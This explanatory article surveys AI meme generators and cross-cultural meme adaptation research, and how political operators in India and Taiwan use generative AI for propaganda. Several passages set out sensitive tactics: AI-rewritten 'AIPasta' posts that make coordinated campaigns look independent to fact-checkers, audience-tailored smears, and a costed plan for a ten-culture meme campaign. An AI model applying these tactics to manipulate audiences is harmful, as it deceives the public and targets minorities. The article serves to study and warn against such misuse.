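# AI meme generators and culturally tailored propaganda: how they are misused and what is proposed against it

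## What are AI meme generators, and what is the worry about them?

An internet meme is an image, video or phrase that people copy, alter and pass on, usually as a joke that depends on shared references. An AI meme generator is any system that uses generative AI (software that produces new text, images or video on request) to make a meme's picture, caption or both. Some of these systems can also adapt an existing meme for people in another culture. Researchers worry that the same ability would let a propagandist tailor one message to many audiences at little cost.

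The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word *meme* in his 1976 book *The Selfish Gene* for a unit of culture that passes from person to person by imitation. According to The Living Glossary of Digital Narrative, a reference work from the University of Bergen, he wanted a word that rhymed with *gene* because the idea was part of a larger attempt to apply evolutionary theory to culture. Internet users later applied the word to the jokes they forwarded to one another, which they often changed on purpose. The media scholar Limor Shifman, quoted in PopMatters, defines an internet meme as a group of digital items that share features of content, form or stance, whose makers knew of the other items, and which many users circulated, imitated or transformed. By this definition, no software can produce a meme by itself. It can produce a picture in the style of one, and people decide whether to pass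 it on. In everyday speech, a single picture is also called a meme.

What a meme means depends on its picture, its caption and what the viewer already knows. *Beyond Translation* (Zhao, Zhang and Ignat, 2026), a study of how well AI models adapt memes between China and the United States, gives a harmless example with Bugs Bunny. In the caption, a family remarks, "Look who's up so early", and a second line presents the picture as the speaker's mental state after a whole night spent on an assignment. Separately, the picture is just a cartoon rabbit and the caption is a mild complaint about homework. The viewer has to work out that the family thinks the student got up early when the student has not been to bed, and also has to know that in this kind of meme a cartoon character stands for the person who posts it.

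Translating a meme's words is often not enough, because so much of the joke lies outside them. Zhao and colleagues point out that a meme that works for Americans may fail in China, even when the translation contains no errors, because the humour or the symbols mean little there. They study transcreation, which means reworking content for another culture so that it keeps its intent and effect, even if its words and images change.

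### From captioned templates to generated memes

For a long time, people made memes from existing pictures by putting large text over a familiar photograph or cartoon. Cat pictures called lolcats popularized this format, known as the image macro. Meme-making websites then offered templates, so a user only had to pick one and type a joke, and the software placed the text.

Text-to-image models such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, all released in 2022, generate an image from a written description, so the user no longer needs a stock picture. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) explains how this differs from a deepfake in the original sense. The maker of a deepfake lays a person's face or body over existing footage or alters the footage to fit different audio, whereas a generative tool creates the whole image.

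Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a very large number of captioned pictures and have the model learn to predict the noise so that it can remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a written description. The finished picture fits the description and need not match any picture in the training data.

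A diffusion model can draw a tired rabbit on request, but someone still has to come up with the idea. A vision-language model can do much of that work. It takes images and text as input and answers in text, so a user can give it a meme, ask what the joke is, and then ask for a caption that would make the same joke to a different audience. Zhao and colleagues combined the two kinds of model. A vision-language model interprets the original meme, writes the new caption and suggests what the new picture should look like. A diffusion model then draws the picture, and a simple program puts the text on top. Both models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them outside the maker's control. The researchers wrote instructions for the models instead of training either one further.

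### Misinformation, disinformation and propaganda

Suppose someone uses such a tool to make a cartoon of a finance minister asleep at a desk, under the caption "Unemployment: 9 per cent". If the true rate is 5 per cent, the meme is misinformation, which is false or misleading content whatever the intent of the person who shares it. If the person who made the meme knew the figure was wrong and posted it to deceive, it is also disinformation. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025), in *Slopaganda*, describe a fairly stable consensus among scholars that the intent to deceive separates the two.

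Propaganda is communication designed to shape a public's views for someone's ends, whether it is true, false or neither. Suppose a rival party commissions a meme that shows a minister asleep, with a caption giving the unemployment rate as 9 per cent, so that voters will think of the minister as lazy. The meme is propaganda even if the figure is correct and nobody takes the drawing as evidence that the minister was asleep. *Postdigital Propaganda*, a 2026 dissertation, traces the word to a Vatican body that Pope Gregory XV founded in 1622 to spread Catholic doctrine. Its founders certainly did not think they were spreading falsehoods.

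Klincewicz and colleagues argue that a propagandist can use only true information, by directing attention to some facts and away from others. One of their examples is the American news site Breitbart, which had a "Black Crime" tag but no tag for crimes by white people. Even if every story under that tag were accurate, a regular reader would learn to connect race with crime.

Memes suit propaganda because they work largely by association. In an April 2026 article that Asia Times republished, Alfano and Klincewicz discuss viral videos, reportedly made by a team of Iranians, that show Donald Trump, Satan and others as Lego figures. They hope no viewer believes that Trump and Satan are really plotting together. They think the videos are meant to link Trump with Satan and the United States with evil, without stating anything that could be refuted. The same problem changed the focus of *Postdigital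 Propaganda*, which began in 2022 as research into disinformation on TikTok and ended as a study of propaganda. Material such as AI-generated babies riding on eagles was not strictly disinformation but still seemed to matter politically.

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) studied influencers, political consultants and advertisers in India, and people who work against propaganda in India and Taiwan. It found that deception was neither the main reason for using AI nor the main way it had an effect. The Indian creators wanted to persuade, and often made their use of AI obvious to lower their legal and reputational risks. They have a motive to describe their work this way, but the Taiwanese defenders, who have no such motive, also regarded deception as only one part of a wider effort to distort how common certain narratives appear to be online.

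The same meme can be satire for its first audience and misinformation for a later one. Alfano and Klincewicz note that a joke can spread beyond the setting in which people understood it as a joke, so that others take it seriously. Scholars call this context collapse. Moving a meme between cultures plausibly adds to this risk, since the new audience may lack the knowledge needed to recognize the joke.

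### The word "slopaganda"

In 2025, Klincewicz and colleagues joined *slop* and *propaganda* to name AI-made propaganda *slopaganda*. They defined it as unwanted AI-generated content spread to manipulate beliefs for political ends, and the definition does not require the content to be false. *Slop* once meant waste and animal feed, and people began to apply it to AI-generated images after text-to-image models appeared, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people understand the term.

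Klincewicz and colleagues use "slopaganda" fairly narrowly, to mean a large number of items that someone produces and then distributes to selected groups. They exclude the AI-generated images Trump posted during the 2024 US presidential campaign, which suggested that the singer Taylor Swift had endorsed him, because this was a one-off act that relied on the size of his following. They observe that a newspaper is the same for every reader, while generative AI can tailor the message to a reader's location, habits or personality. The American cases in their paper are mostly precursors, and the argument was largely a forecast. They are not alarmed by every such claim, and think the panic over Cambridge Analytica, the company that aimed political advertising at profiled voters in 2016, was unjustified.

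By April 2026, Alfano and Klincewicz thought the situation had become far worse than they had expected, and they were using the word more freely. Their examples now included a single video that Trump posted in October 2025, in which he flies a fighter jet and dumps faeces on protesters. They had also widened their account of propaganda to cover the manipulation of emotions, attention and memory as well as beliefs.

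Merriam-Webster's June 2026 entry for *slopaganda* defines it as "propaganda made with AI". In December, Oxford University Press reported in *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026) that use of the word had risen by 1,300% in a year. Oxford's definition covers only propaganda that is low-quality and widely distributed. This excludes some of what a good meme generator might be used for, because a meme carefully adapted to a small community may be neither.

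### The misuse that Zhao and colleagues foresee

*Beyond Translation* (February 2026) raises the specific concern about cultural adaptation in the last two sentences of its ethics section. Zhao and colleagues write that tools for meme transcreation "could be misused to spread culturally-adapted misinformation or propaganda". They name "content verification protocols and transparency about automated generation" as remedies.

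They assert both the risk and the remedies without testing either. Before the experiments, they removed political and offensive memes from their collection by hand. Their evaluators then judged the quality of the captions and pictures, whether the memes suited the new culture, and whether they kept the original intent. Nobody tried to adapt a false claim or a piece of propaganda, or checked whether verification or disclosure would affect viewers. The closest thing to a safety result is that human evaluators rated 92.8% of the output as not offensive, but this has little bearing on the risk because a false claim can be inoffensive.

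The warning is still worth taking seriously because of what the system is for. Zhao and colleagues want to replace a meme's cultural references while keeping what the meme is meant to express or satirise. The procedure doesn't require that intent to be innocent, so if it works for a joke about homework, it might also work for a smear against a minority. How well it would work is unclear. Joy was the dominant emotion in about 70% of the memes they collected, and they concede that their scores for preserving intent may be too optimistic for emotionally complex material, which would include much political satire.

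Zhao and colleagues also recommend that people treat the tool's output as a draft and keep a human in charge. This is sensible advice for avoiding clumsy stereotypes and accidental offence, but it offers no protection when the human in charge is a propagandist, because their corrections would improve the meme.

That leaves verification and transparency, which covers both provenance marking and AI labels. Content verification means checking whether what a piece of content says or implies is true. Provenance marking means recording where the content came from and how it was changed, either in data attached to the file or in a signal placed in the picture itself. An AI label states only that content was made or altered with AI. Other proposals include teaching people to recognise manipulation before they meet it and taxing AI companies to pay for regulation and education, both of which Klincewicz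 and Alfano have discussed.

These questions are separate, though easily confused, and content made by AI is not necessarily false. A genuine photograph with a complete record of its origin can have a false caption, and every figure in an AI-generated chart can be correct. In the case of the sleeping minister, a fact-checker would confirm that unemployment is 9 per cent and find nothing to correct. A provenance record might identify the program that produced the drawing, but not necessarily who paid for it. The label would tell viewers that AI drew the cartoon, though none of them had mistaken it for a photograph.

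## How does a machine adapt a meme to another culture, and how well does it do it?

Machine adaptation of memes grew out of work on other kinds of pictures. In *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?* (2024), Khanuja, Ramamoorthy and colleagues proposed a new task for generative models, translating an image to make it relevant to people in another culture. They built three pipelines for the task, each a chain of programs in which every program works on the output of the one before. Memes are harder to adapt than most pictures because the image and the words have to change together, and the result should still be funny.

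### The pipeline of Zhao and colleagues

The pipeline in *Beyond Translation* has three stages. In the first, the vision-language model LLaVA 1.6 receives the original meme and instructions to act as an expert in cultural adaptation. Before it writes the caption and describes the picture, it has to pick out the source culture's references, idioms and symbols, state the central message or joke, and find equivalents in the target culture.

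In the second stage, the diffusion model FLUX.1 draws the picture, following a fixed instruction to use high contrast, recognisable characters and a composition that suits overlaid text. Zhao (2025) identifies the version as FLUX.1 Schnell, a variant built for speed, in *Bridging Cultural Gaps with Vision-Language Models for Automated Meme Transcreation*, a master's thesis on an earlier form of the system. The third stage only adds the caption.

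FLUX.1 works only from the written description, so any mistakes in the description carry over to the image. One description asks for Tom, the cat from *Tom and Jerry*, in "his usual red shirt" and Jerry in "his classic blue sweater", though neither usually wears clothes in the cartoons.

One of the successful adaptations starts from a meme of a person raiding a refrigerator. Its caption reads "Nobody: Absolutely nobody: Me at 3 am:", a stock American format in which the speaker does something no one asked for. In the Chinese version, a cartoon cat stares at food under the words "Me at 2 am". Zhao and colleagues explain that animals are popular in Chinese memes and that the change from 3 am to 2 am reflects Chinese sleeping habits. The second explanation seems far-fetched, but dropping the "Nobody" lines was sensible because they mean little to someone who doesn't know the format.

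A Chinese meme about *neijuan*, usually translated as "involution", went less well. The word describes a contest in which everyone works harder and harder and nobody gains. The pipeline turned an exhausted student into an office worker with the caption "The grind never stops", which keeps the hard work but drops the complaint about a system that forces people to compete. The worst example that Zhao and colleagues print also lost its social criticism. The pipeline turned the caption "Attempts at equality satisfy no one" into a cheerful New Year greeting with *Looney Tunes* characters and the promise of a family photo.

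### The scores, and a conflict between them

Zhao and colleagues collected 3,150 US memes from Reddit and 3,165 Chinese memes from the social networks Weibo and Xiaohongshu, and the pipeline adapted each one to the other culture. Three bilingual raters scored 628 of the resulting 6,315 pairs from 1 to 5 on caption, picture, the match between the two, cultural fit and intent. Zhao and colleagues report an average score of 4.07.

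They also report that adaptation from American to Chinese worked better than the reverse, by 4.48 to 3.93. Their own table of results has it the other way round for all three raters:

| | Chinese to US | US to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, a communication scholar | 4.55 | 4.28 |
| Rater 2, trained in comparative cultural studies | 4.21 | 3.96 |
| Rater 3, a professional translator | 3.45 | 3.17 |
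| Average of the three raters | 4.07 | 3.80 |
| Averages stated in the paper's text | 3.93 | 4.48 |

The table also shows that the headline score of 4.07 is the average for the Chinese-to-US direction only. The average over both directions is 3.94, which agrees with the overall figures the paper gives for each rater elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues do not seem to have published a correction. The dataset's download page, *Cross-Cultural Meme Transcreation Dataset* by the user YZhao09, gives the number of pairs in each direction and defines the scores but doesn't list their averages.

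Some evidence supports the text over the table. Zhao and colleagues note that American memes often use characters known around the world, whereas Chinese memes rely more on wordplay and unstated knowledge. In a later comparison by another team, an AI judge also gave this pipeline higher marks for its Chinese output. But the original study's table shows higher averages for the American output from all six AI judges, as well as from the three people. The direction of the difference remains uncertain, so this paper shouldn't be used to argue that propaganda travels more easily one way than the other.

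A second problem concerns the AI judges. Zhao and colleagues report that the scores given by one of them, Qwen-VL-Max, correlated at 0.92 with the first human rater's and at 0.89 with the third's, while those two raters correlated at only 0.58 with each other. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly.) If all three figures came from the same set of scores, this would be impossible, because two raters who agree that closely with the same judge must correlate with each other at about 0.65 or more. The figures may come from different subsets or different ways of averaging. Whatever the explanation, the claim that an AI model can stand in for human raters here needs more support. LLaVA 1.6, the same kind of model that wrote the captions, showed practically no correlation with people when it acted as a judge.

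### TransMeme

*TransMeme* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among five "agents", AI models with separate roles and instructions. All the models come from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents coordinate through a shared record that each one reads and adds to.

The *Interpreter* analyses the original meme and identifies the joke, how it works, the attitude it expresses and the background knowledge needed to understand it. It also identifies how far the joke depends on something in the picture, such as a facial expression, and whether the picture is a fixed template.

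The *Coordinator* then chooses a route. A simple meme may need only light rewriting, while one with a strong cultural reference or a phrase that would mislead if translated literally goes through the full process.

The *Adapter* makes a plan before any caption is written. It estimates what the new audience would not understand and chooses among three levels of change: translate literally, rephrase slightly, or replace the cultural reference with another. It also decides which parts of the picture to keep.

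The *Rewriter* produces three possible captions that follow the plan. It is a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, which Zheng and colleagues trained further on 500 Chinese and 500 English slang or colloquial expressions. For each expression the model wrote several translations, and people ranked them. The training method, direct preference optimization, turns such rankings into a quantity for the model to reduce:

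$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big), \quad \text{where } r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the source text with its constraints, *y⁺* is a translation that people preferred, and *y⁻* is one they ranked lower. The model being trained gives a translation the probability π_θ, and before training it gave the probability π_ref. So *r(y)* is positive if training has made a translation more likely and negative if less likely. The loss falls as *r* for the preferred translation rises above *r* for the lower-ranked one. The function σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts.

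The *Critic* scores the three captions, picks the best and checks it against the plan and the picture. If something is wrong, it sends the meme back with a note on what to change. An execution layer then produces the final image, either replacing only the words or editing the picture too.

One meme that Zheng and colleagues show contains a red envelope, which people in China use to give money at New Year, weddings and other occasions. An American viewer who doesn't know the custom may see only an ordinary envelope. Translating the caption wouldn't solve this, so TransMeme replaced the envelope with a record of a money transfer, which makes it clear that somebody has sent money. The caption has to change too, because a line about opening an envelope would no longer make sense. The transfer record has none of the envelope's festive or family associations, which matters if the joke was about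 the occasion rather than the money.

A second example is adapting an American meme for China. In the meme, someone celebrates an 18th birthday in a bar. The joke is that the person is apparently already a regular, although the drinking age in the United States is 21. In China, shops may sell alcohol to 18-year-olds, so a literal translation would describe an ordinary birthday.

### How TransMeme compared with simpler methods

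Zheng and colleagues tested TransMeme and three other systems on the same memes. Two of the three used models similar to TransMeme's. In the one-shot method, an image model produced the adapted meme in a single step. In the structured method, a single vision-language model worked through the whole task under detailed instructions and passed its plan to the image model. The third was the pipeline of Zhao and colleagues. Five bilingual raters judged the results for 200 memes, half in each direction, without knowing which system had made each version.

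| System | Intent | Cultural adaptation | Fit of image and text | Expression | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransMeme | 3.95 | 4.10 | 4.11 | 4.33 | 4.12 |
| Structured single agent | 3.39 | 3.14 | 3.38 | 2.48 | 3.10 |
| Zhao and colleagues' pipeline | 1.72 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| One-shot generation | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.22 |

The comparison between TransMeme and the structured single agent is the best test of whether dividing the work helps, because the two use similar underlying models. The older pipeline is at a disadvantage because it uses older models and always generates a new picture. TransMeme can keep the original picture, which helps when it is a template that people everywhere recognise.

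Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the extra training, the Rewriter's captions fell from 4.18 to 2.84 on an AI judge's scale. Qwen3-Max, a much larger model without that training, scored 3.84. Qwen3-Max was also the judge, so any preference for its own style should have worked against the smaller model. At least for this narrow task, training on a thousand ranked expressions appears to have helped more than using a much larger model.

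The Adapter used cultural planning for 181 of 1,000 memes, 155 of which were Chinese memes being adapted into English. Another AI judge preferred the full system to a version without the planning for 180 of these 181 memes. The Critic sent 125 memes back for revision, mostly because of a cultural mismatch or a change in meaning, and the judge preferred the revised version for 105 of them. These results are very one-sided and come from judges in the same model family as the system, so the human ratings are better evidence.

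### Why did one pipeline score both 4.07 and 1.81?

The raters for Zhao and colleagues judged the output of one system. Those for TransMeme scored and ranked four versions of each meme, and a mediocre meme looks worse next to one that works.

Raters also differed in strictness. In the original study, their average scores for the same kind of output ranged from 3.31 to 4.42. Strictness can't fully explain the gap between the two studies, though, because even 3.31 is far above the other study's 1.81. The choice of what to measure doesn't explain it either. Both studies asked whether the meme kept its original intent, and on that question the pipeline averaged about 3.67 with its makers' raters and 1.72 with the others.

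The rerun may have produced worse memes. Small changes to the instructions or model settings can greatly change what such systems generate, and a team testing a rival's method has less reason to tune it carefully. Each team's own system also scored about 4.1 in its own study.

The ranking is probably more trustworthy than any of the averages. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Perception to Punchline* that people can compare the humour of memes fairly reliably when the memes share a template, and much less reliably when they don't. The TransMeme raters compared versions of the same original, which is close to comparing memes that share a template. Their results are therefore good evidence that TransMeme is better than the earlier pipeline, but they don't establish that a meme with a score of 4 would pass as a local one.

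TransMeme fell short more often on humour than on cultural knowledge. When an AI judge ranked the four systems on 1,000 memes, TransMeme came first 600 times. Zheng and colleagues checked the other 400 by hand and assigned each a main fault. The humour was weak in 271 (67.8%), the words did not suit the picture in 108 (27.0%), and the system had missed a piece of cultural knowledge in only 21 (5.3%). A meme could be quite good and still come second, so not all 400 were failures. Typically, the adapted meme was easy to understand and kept its intent, but was less witty or less natural than the one ranked first.

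### Are AI-made memes as good as human ones?

The adaptation studies compare machines only with each other, but *One Does Not Simply Meme Alone* (Wu, Weber and Müller, 2025) also tested people. In the study, 98 participants wrote captions about work, food and sports for well-known meme pictures, some alone and others with help from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. They spent four to five minutes on each picture and chose their favourite ideas. GPT-4o also wrote captions on its own. A second group of 98 people then rated samples of 150 memes from each condition.

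On average, the raters found the AI's memes funnier and more creative than those people made, with or without its help. They also said they would be more likely to share the AI's memes than those people made alone. People who had help from the AI did no better than those who worked alone. Most of the AI's advantage came from memes about work, and there was no significant difference for memes about food or sports. People made most of the four funniest memes.

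The human competition was not especially strong. The participants were paid volunteers with a few minutes for each picture, and nothing suggests that they were practised at making memes. Li and colleagues set a harder test by using human-made memes that had circulated on the internet. Their AI judge ranked these above the memes from every AI system they tested, and did so again with 20 templates that were not in their own system's training data. In a separate check, the judge's rankings correlated fairly well with people's (0.72). Human raters gave GPT-4o's memes 2.70 out of 5 for humour. The best system in the study, which Li and colleagues had trained for the purpose, scored 2.83.

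The two studies are fairly consistent. AI can write a better caption than the average person produces on request, but the memes that survive on the internet are the best of a very large number of attempts. Both studies used models that are now well behind the leading ones, so the gap between AI captions and the best human ones may have narrowed. Neither study tested memes for a foreign audience.

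### Do the models understand other cultures?

A system that misreads the original joke will probably adapt it badly. In *MemeBridge*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested comprehension with 621 memes that Americans had submitted and explained. Chinese participants chose the right explanation from three options 58.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 75.4%, and three smaller models scored between 52.8% and 68.8%. Random guessing would give about 33%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage, because the related model GPT-4 had reworded the correct explanations and written one of the two wrong ones.

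The other wrong answer came from the Americans, who had tried to predict how a foreigner might misunderstand the meme. Chinese participants chose the Americans' wrong answer 17.1% of the time and GPT-4's 24.0% of the time. The Americans knew their own culture well but were not very good at predicting how others would misread it. Zhu and colleagues do not claim that GPT-4 understands Chinese misreadings better than Americans do, since its wrong answers may have been tempting for other reasons, such as their style or length.

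Models are also worse at grasping the point of a joke than at recognising what is in the picture. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a range of models on existing tests. On one that requires filling in the missing content of a meme's explanation, the best model scored 60.4%, compared with 81.9% for people. Versions of a model that reason at length before answering did better on some tests and worse on others. Most of the models were open-weight and modest in size, and the best known was GPT-4o, so these results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

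Wordplay makes Chinese memes particularly hard to adapt. *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (2025) tested how well language models explain Chinese internet memes and found that they had the most trouble with quotations, abbreviations and puns on words that sound alike. These puns have no equivalent in English, so a system that can explain one must still write a new joke to adapt the meme.

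Researchers often attribute such gaps to training data. Seetharaman, Nawaz and Naseem (2026), who tested how well vision-language models detect hateful memes in several languages, describe the models as trained mainly on Western or English-centred material. *SEA-MU*, a test of meme understanding for Southeast Asia, reports the same problem and adds that earlier tests of cultural knowledge mostly measure recall of facts, which a model can manage without being able to reason about a culture. The developer's nationality seems to matter less, since models from Chinese and American companies showed similar patterns on American memes in the *MemeBridge* tests.

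The bias can be hard to see in the output. Zhao and colleagues present the Bugs Bunny meme about the all-night assignment as one of their successful adaptations for Chinese viewers. It works because many people in China know American cartoons, but this convenient approach works only for cultures where those cartoons are familiar. Some raters in the study noticed shallow substitutions of this kind, where the picture changed without much thought about the new setting.

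There is little evidence on other cultures. The Southeast Asian test measures whether a model understands memes, which is only the first step in adapting them. *MPTc-Bench* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests adaptation across markets, but with film posters. The two systems for adapting memes have been tested only between Chinese and English, two languages with enormous amounts of text and images online. TransMeme's low rate of cultural errors may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would handle Burmese or Amharic.

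### From jokes to propaganda

TransMeme, like the earlier pipeline, separates a meme's purpose from its cultural references, so it raises the same concern about smears. Both teams have published their code. The Rewriter's training also suggests that a small collection of slang, ranked by people who know it, could help a modest model write for a particular community.

The weakness in humour is only limited reassurance, because a meme that links a minority with crime doesn't have to be funny to work, as satire largely does. It needs only a familiar symbol and a caption that sounds natural. TransMeme rarely lacked the cultural knowledge for this, at least when adapting memes between China and the English-speaking world.

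Neither team tested propaganda. Zheng and colleagues followed the design of the earlier test, which excluded political memes, so both sets of scores are for light material about work, school and life online. Political memes may be harder to adapt, since they often depend on recent events and local grudges. The examples about involution and equality suggest that adaptation can remove social criticism, although two memes are not enough to show a pattern. Newer models may well do better than these scores indicate.

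The raters were also unlike the audience a propagandist would want to reach. They knew both cultures, so they could recognise references that would puzzle someone who knew only one, and their ratings measured the memes' quality rather than their power to persuade. A propagandist without raters who know both cultures would have trouble telling good adaptations from bad ones. An AI judge could help choose, but in the TransMeme study its scores for cultural adaptation agreed least with those of human raters, and this is what an outsider would need help judging.

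## What do propagandists gain from these tools, and what holds them back?

A propagandist who cannot judge whether a foreign joke works may still find other uses for these tools. Daepp and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft Research, give the most detailed account of how political operators use them. They studied Taiwan and India around the 2024 national elections, choosing these places partly because both face a great deal of online propaganda.

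The team held 55 interviews with 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India. In Taiwan, in the weeks before and after the January vote, they interviewed only "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and officials. In India, just after voting ended in June, they also interviewed "creators", who make online content. The Indian creators' own explanations are valuable because much research on political deepfakes starts from press reports or incident databases. The study has no such explanations from creators in Taiwan or from the foreign operations that worried the defenders there. It also did not interview ordinary viewers, so it is better evidence of what operators were trying to do than of whether they succeeded.

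### Obvious and hidden uses of AI

Defenders in both places saw relatively few deceptive AI pictures and recordings of candidates, though they had expected AI to produce mainly these. The technology reporter Nilesh Christopher told the team that people in India were using deepfakes only to reach voters and make political memes. Daepp and colleagues sorted the AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI use was obvious and whether they promoted or attacked the politician.

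| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotes the subject** | *Soft fake*: India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, shown with religious iconography | *Auth fake*: a candidate's speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's permission |
| **Attacks the subject** | *Deep roast*: two opposition leaders' faces placed in a Bollywood scene about the characters' failures in life | *Deepfake*: a US congressman's speech with altered words |

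Journalists and researchers often call all four of these deepfakes. Daepp and colleagues use the word only for hidden attacks, and argue that the broader usage led defenders to prepare for a small part of the problem. The cartoon of the sleeping finance minister would be a deep roast, as would most memes that mock a politician.

When Indian creators made their use of AI obvious, they sometimes added a label or watermark, but more often they relied on the style to show it. The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav described making a picture of a candidate "more cartoony" so that nobody would take it for a photograph. In his view, people who understand the message "do not care whether the image is real". The creators wanted to frame how voters saw a candidate, because people tend to interpret later news to fit a frame they already have.

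Daepp and colleagues conclude that this openness did not make the content less persuasive, but they base this largely on the judgement of people who are paid to persuade.

### Languages, media and variation

Daepp and colleagues found that AI helped propagandists more with working across languages, moving between media, and making coordinated posts look unrelated than with producing realistic pictures. Realistic pictures added less because propagandists could already deceive people with simple edits or old footage.

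Shrivastav, a consultant from northern India, said he could now work anywhere in the country. His local staff used ChatGPT to translate their findings into English, which was broken but understandable. AI helped him manage people who already knew the audience, which may be as useful as having it write the propaganda.

In Taiwan, the gain showed in the language skills of suspicious accounts. Ethan Tu, founder of the Taiwanese forum PTT and the research group Taiwan AI Labs, had noticed accounts that joined quarrels on PTT while also joining quarrels in the United States in good English. He doubted that real Taiwanese users could switch so quickly and so well. Defenders had also relied on a simpler clue. Mainland China uses simplified characters and Taiwan uses traditional ones, so conversion mistakes often exposed an operation. AI makes such mistakes easier to avoid.

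These examples are mostly about language. They do not show that a machine can choose the right joke or symbol for a new audience, which is harder. Daepp and colleagues also note that the tools were still weak in many of India's smaller languages.

AI also let creators turn text or a still picture into video. One Indian consultant showed the team how to do this with written prompts, and Taiwanese fact-checkers saw content farms, businesses that build online audiences for advertising or for sale, expand from text into video. Most video platforms have no reverse search that would let defenders trace a clip to its source. Many fact-checkers also still published their findings as articles, which people who mainly watch short videos may never see.

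The third gain was variation. Propagandists have long had many accounts post the same text (copypasta), but identical posts are easy to spot. In *AIPasta*, an AI model rewrites the message so each post seems to come from a different person. An Indian influencer told the team that ChatGPT supplied more variety than a hired writer would, and that without variety, fact-checkers would notice that someone was paying for the posts. People still did the posting, because labour in India was cheap. In an experiment that Daepp and colleagues cite, AIPasta also gave readers a stronger impression of a real consensus than copypasta did.

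The Taiwanese defenders worried most about this use. They described campaigns that tried to crowd out other subjects, often without lying. A burst of AIPasta followed a government alert that mistakenly reported a passing satellite as a missile launch. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared such floods to a denial-of-service attack, in which a website receives so many requests that real visitors cannot get through.

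*Precision propaganda* is the use of AI to tailor content to the identity of a narrow audience. Daepp and colleagues named it after precision medicine, in which doctors choose drugs to suit a patient's genes. In India they found videos tailored to viewers' caste and occupation. In another of their examples, which resembles meme transcreation, someone altered an AI image that had gone viral worldwide to draw attention to events of concern to Indians. "All eyes on Reasi", which refers to a district in Jammu and Kashmir, became a trending slogan. The image could draw attention without making a false claim.

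Tailoring can change the argument as well as the setting. In *Slopaganda Turns Stereotypes into Content*, Kaddaoui gives the example of an anti-immigrant message that presents immigrants to some people as a threat to jobs and to others as a threat to their religion, culture or safety. The prejudice is the same, but two people who compare what they saw may not realise that it came from one campaign. The campaign is also harder to detect, because a monitor who follows one community sees only the version made for it.

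### What would a campaign for ten cultures cost?

Published figures for the cost of political fakes are rare. One comes from *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), a brief by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received phone calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make.

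A rough estimate can show how much such savings would matter to a meme campaign. Suppose a propagandist wants to adapt one message to ten cultures, with 20 variants for each, which makes 200 memes. All the prices here are assumptions, chosen as round numbers:

- A person who knows the target culture needs an hour to adapt and draw each meme, at $50 an hour.
- An image generator charges 10 cents a picture, and the propagandist makes five pictures for each one kept. The cost of writing captions with AI is small enough to ignore.
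- A local reviewer charges $100 per culture to choose and correct the 20 memes. Daepp and colleagues paid their Indian interviewees between $100 and $400 each, based on what professional digital consultants earn, so this is at the low end.
- The propagandist pays $5 per thousand views, and wants each meme to get 10,000 views.

| | People adapt the memes | AI adapts the memes |
|---|---|---|
| Making 200 memes | $10,000 | $100 |
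| Local review | Included | $1,000 |
| Two million paid views | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$20,000** | **$11,100** |

Making the memes costs 99% less, but the whole campaign costs only about 45% less. Distribution's share of the budget rises from half to 90%. Even if the image generator were free, the propagandist would save only another $100.

The result depends heavily on how long the human work is assumed to take. A practised designer making twenty variants of one message doesn't need a new idea for each, and might finish each in only 15 minutes. The human campaign would then cost $12,500, and AI would reduce the total by 11%.

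The saving depends even more on distribution. A party or government with millions of followers may not need to buy views. Without that expense, AI lowers the cost from $10,000 to $1,100, nearly all of which goes to reviewers. The tools therefore save the largest share for propagandists who already have an audience, since those with no followers still have to pay for views.

The cost of review also limits how many variants a propagandist can make. Making 200 variants per culture instead of 20 would raise the cost of the pictures to only $1,000, but reviewing them at the same rate would cost $10,000. A propagandist could skip the review and accept that some memes will be puzzling or accidentally funny. That may be tolerable for a flood of anonymous posts, where each one matters little, but it is riskier for a party that posts under its own name.

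The table leaves out the cost of getting caught, which was what the Indian creators talked about most when they explained their restraint.

### Prosecution, reputation and local knowledge

One influencer whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed became more careful about facts after an arrest. The founders of several AI companies said that fear of legal trouble had led them to turn down requests they considered unethical. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI media company, stopped making deepfakes for a time after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal and the prime minister said that deepfakes should be banned. He was starting to attract political clients but no longer wanted them. He and other technologists later published a pledge to be open about their use of AI, and he began to put a visible watermark on his work.

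In Taiwan, anyone who distributes a deepfake of an election candidate can go to prison. Such a law may deter a local campaign or a well-known influencer. It does much less against someone posting anonymously, and very little against an operation in a country that will not prosecute or extradite the people running it.

Concern for reputation can also hold people back. Balram Vishwakarma, who turned a popular Instagram page into a marketing business, said that his industry was small and that he would lose work if people found out he was doing something shady. Anonymous operators have less to lose because they can delete old posts and rename their accounts. But an account's history can still cause embarrassment. One client hired a service to post supportive comments, then found that the same accounts had previously promoted the party she opposed.

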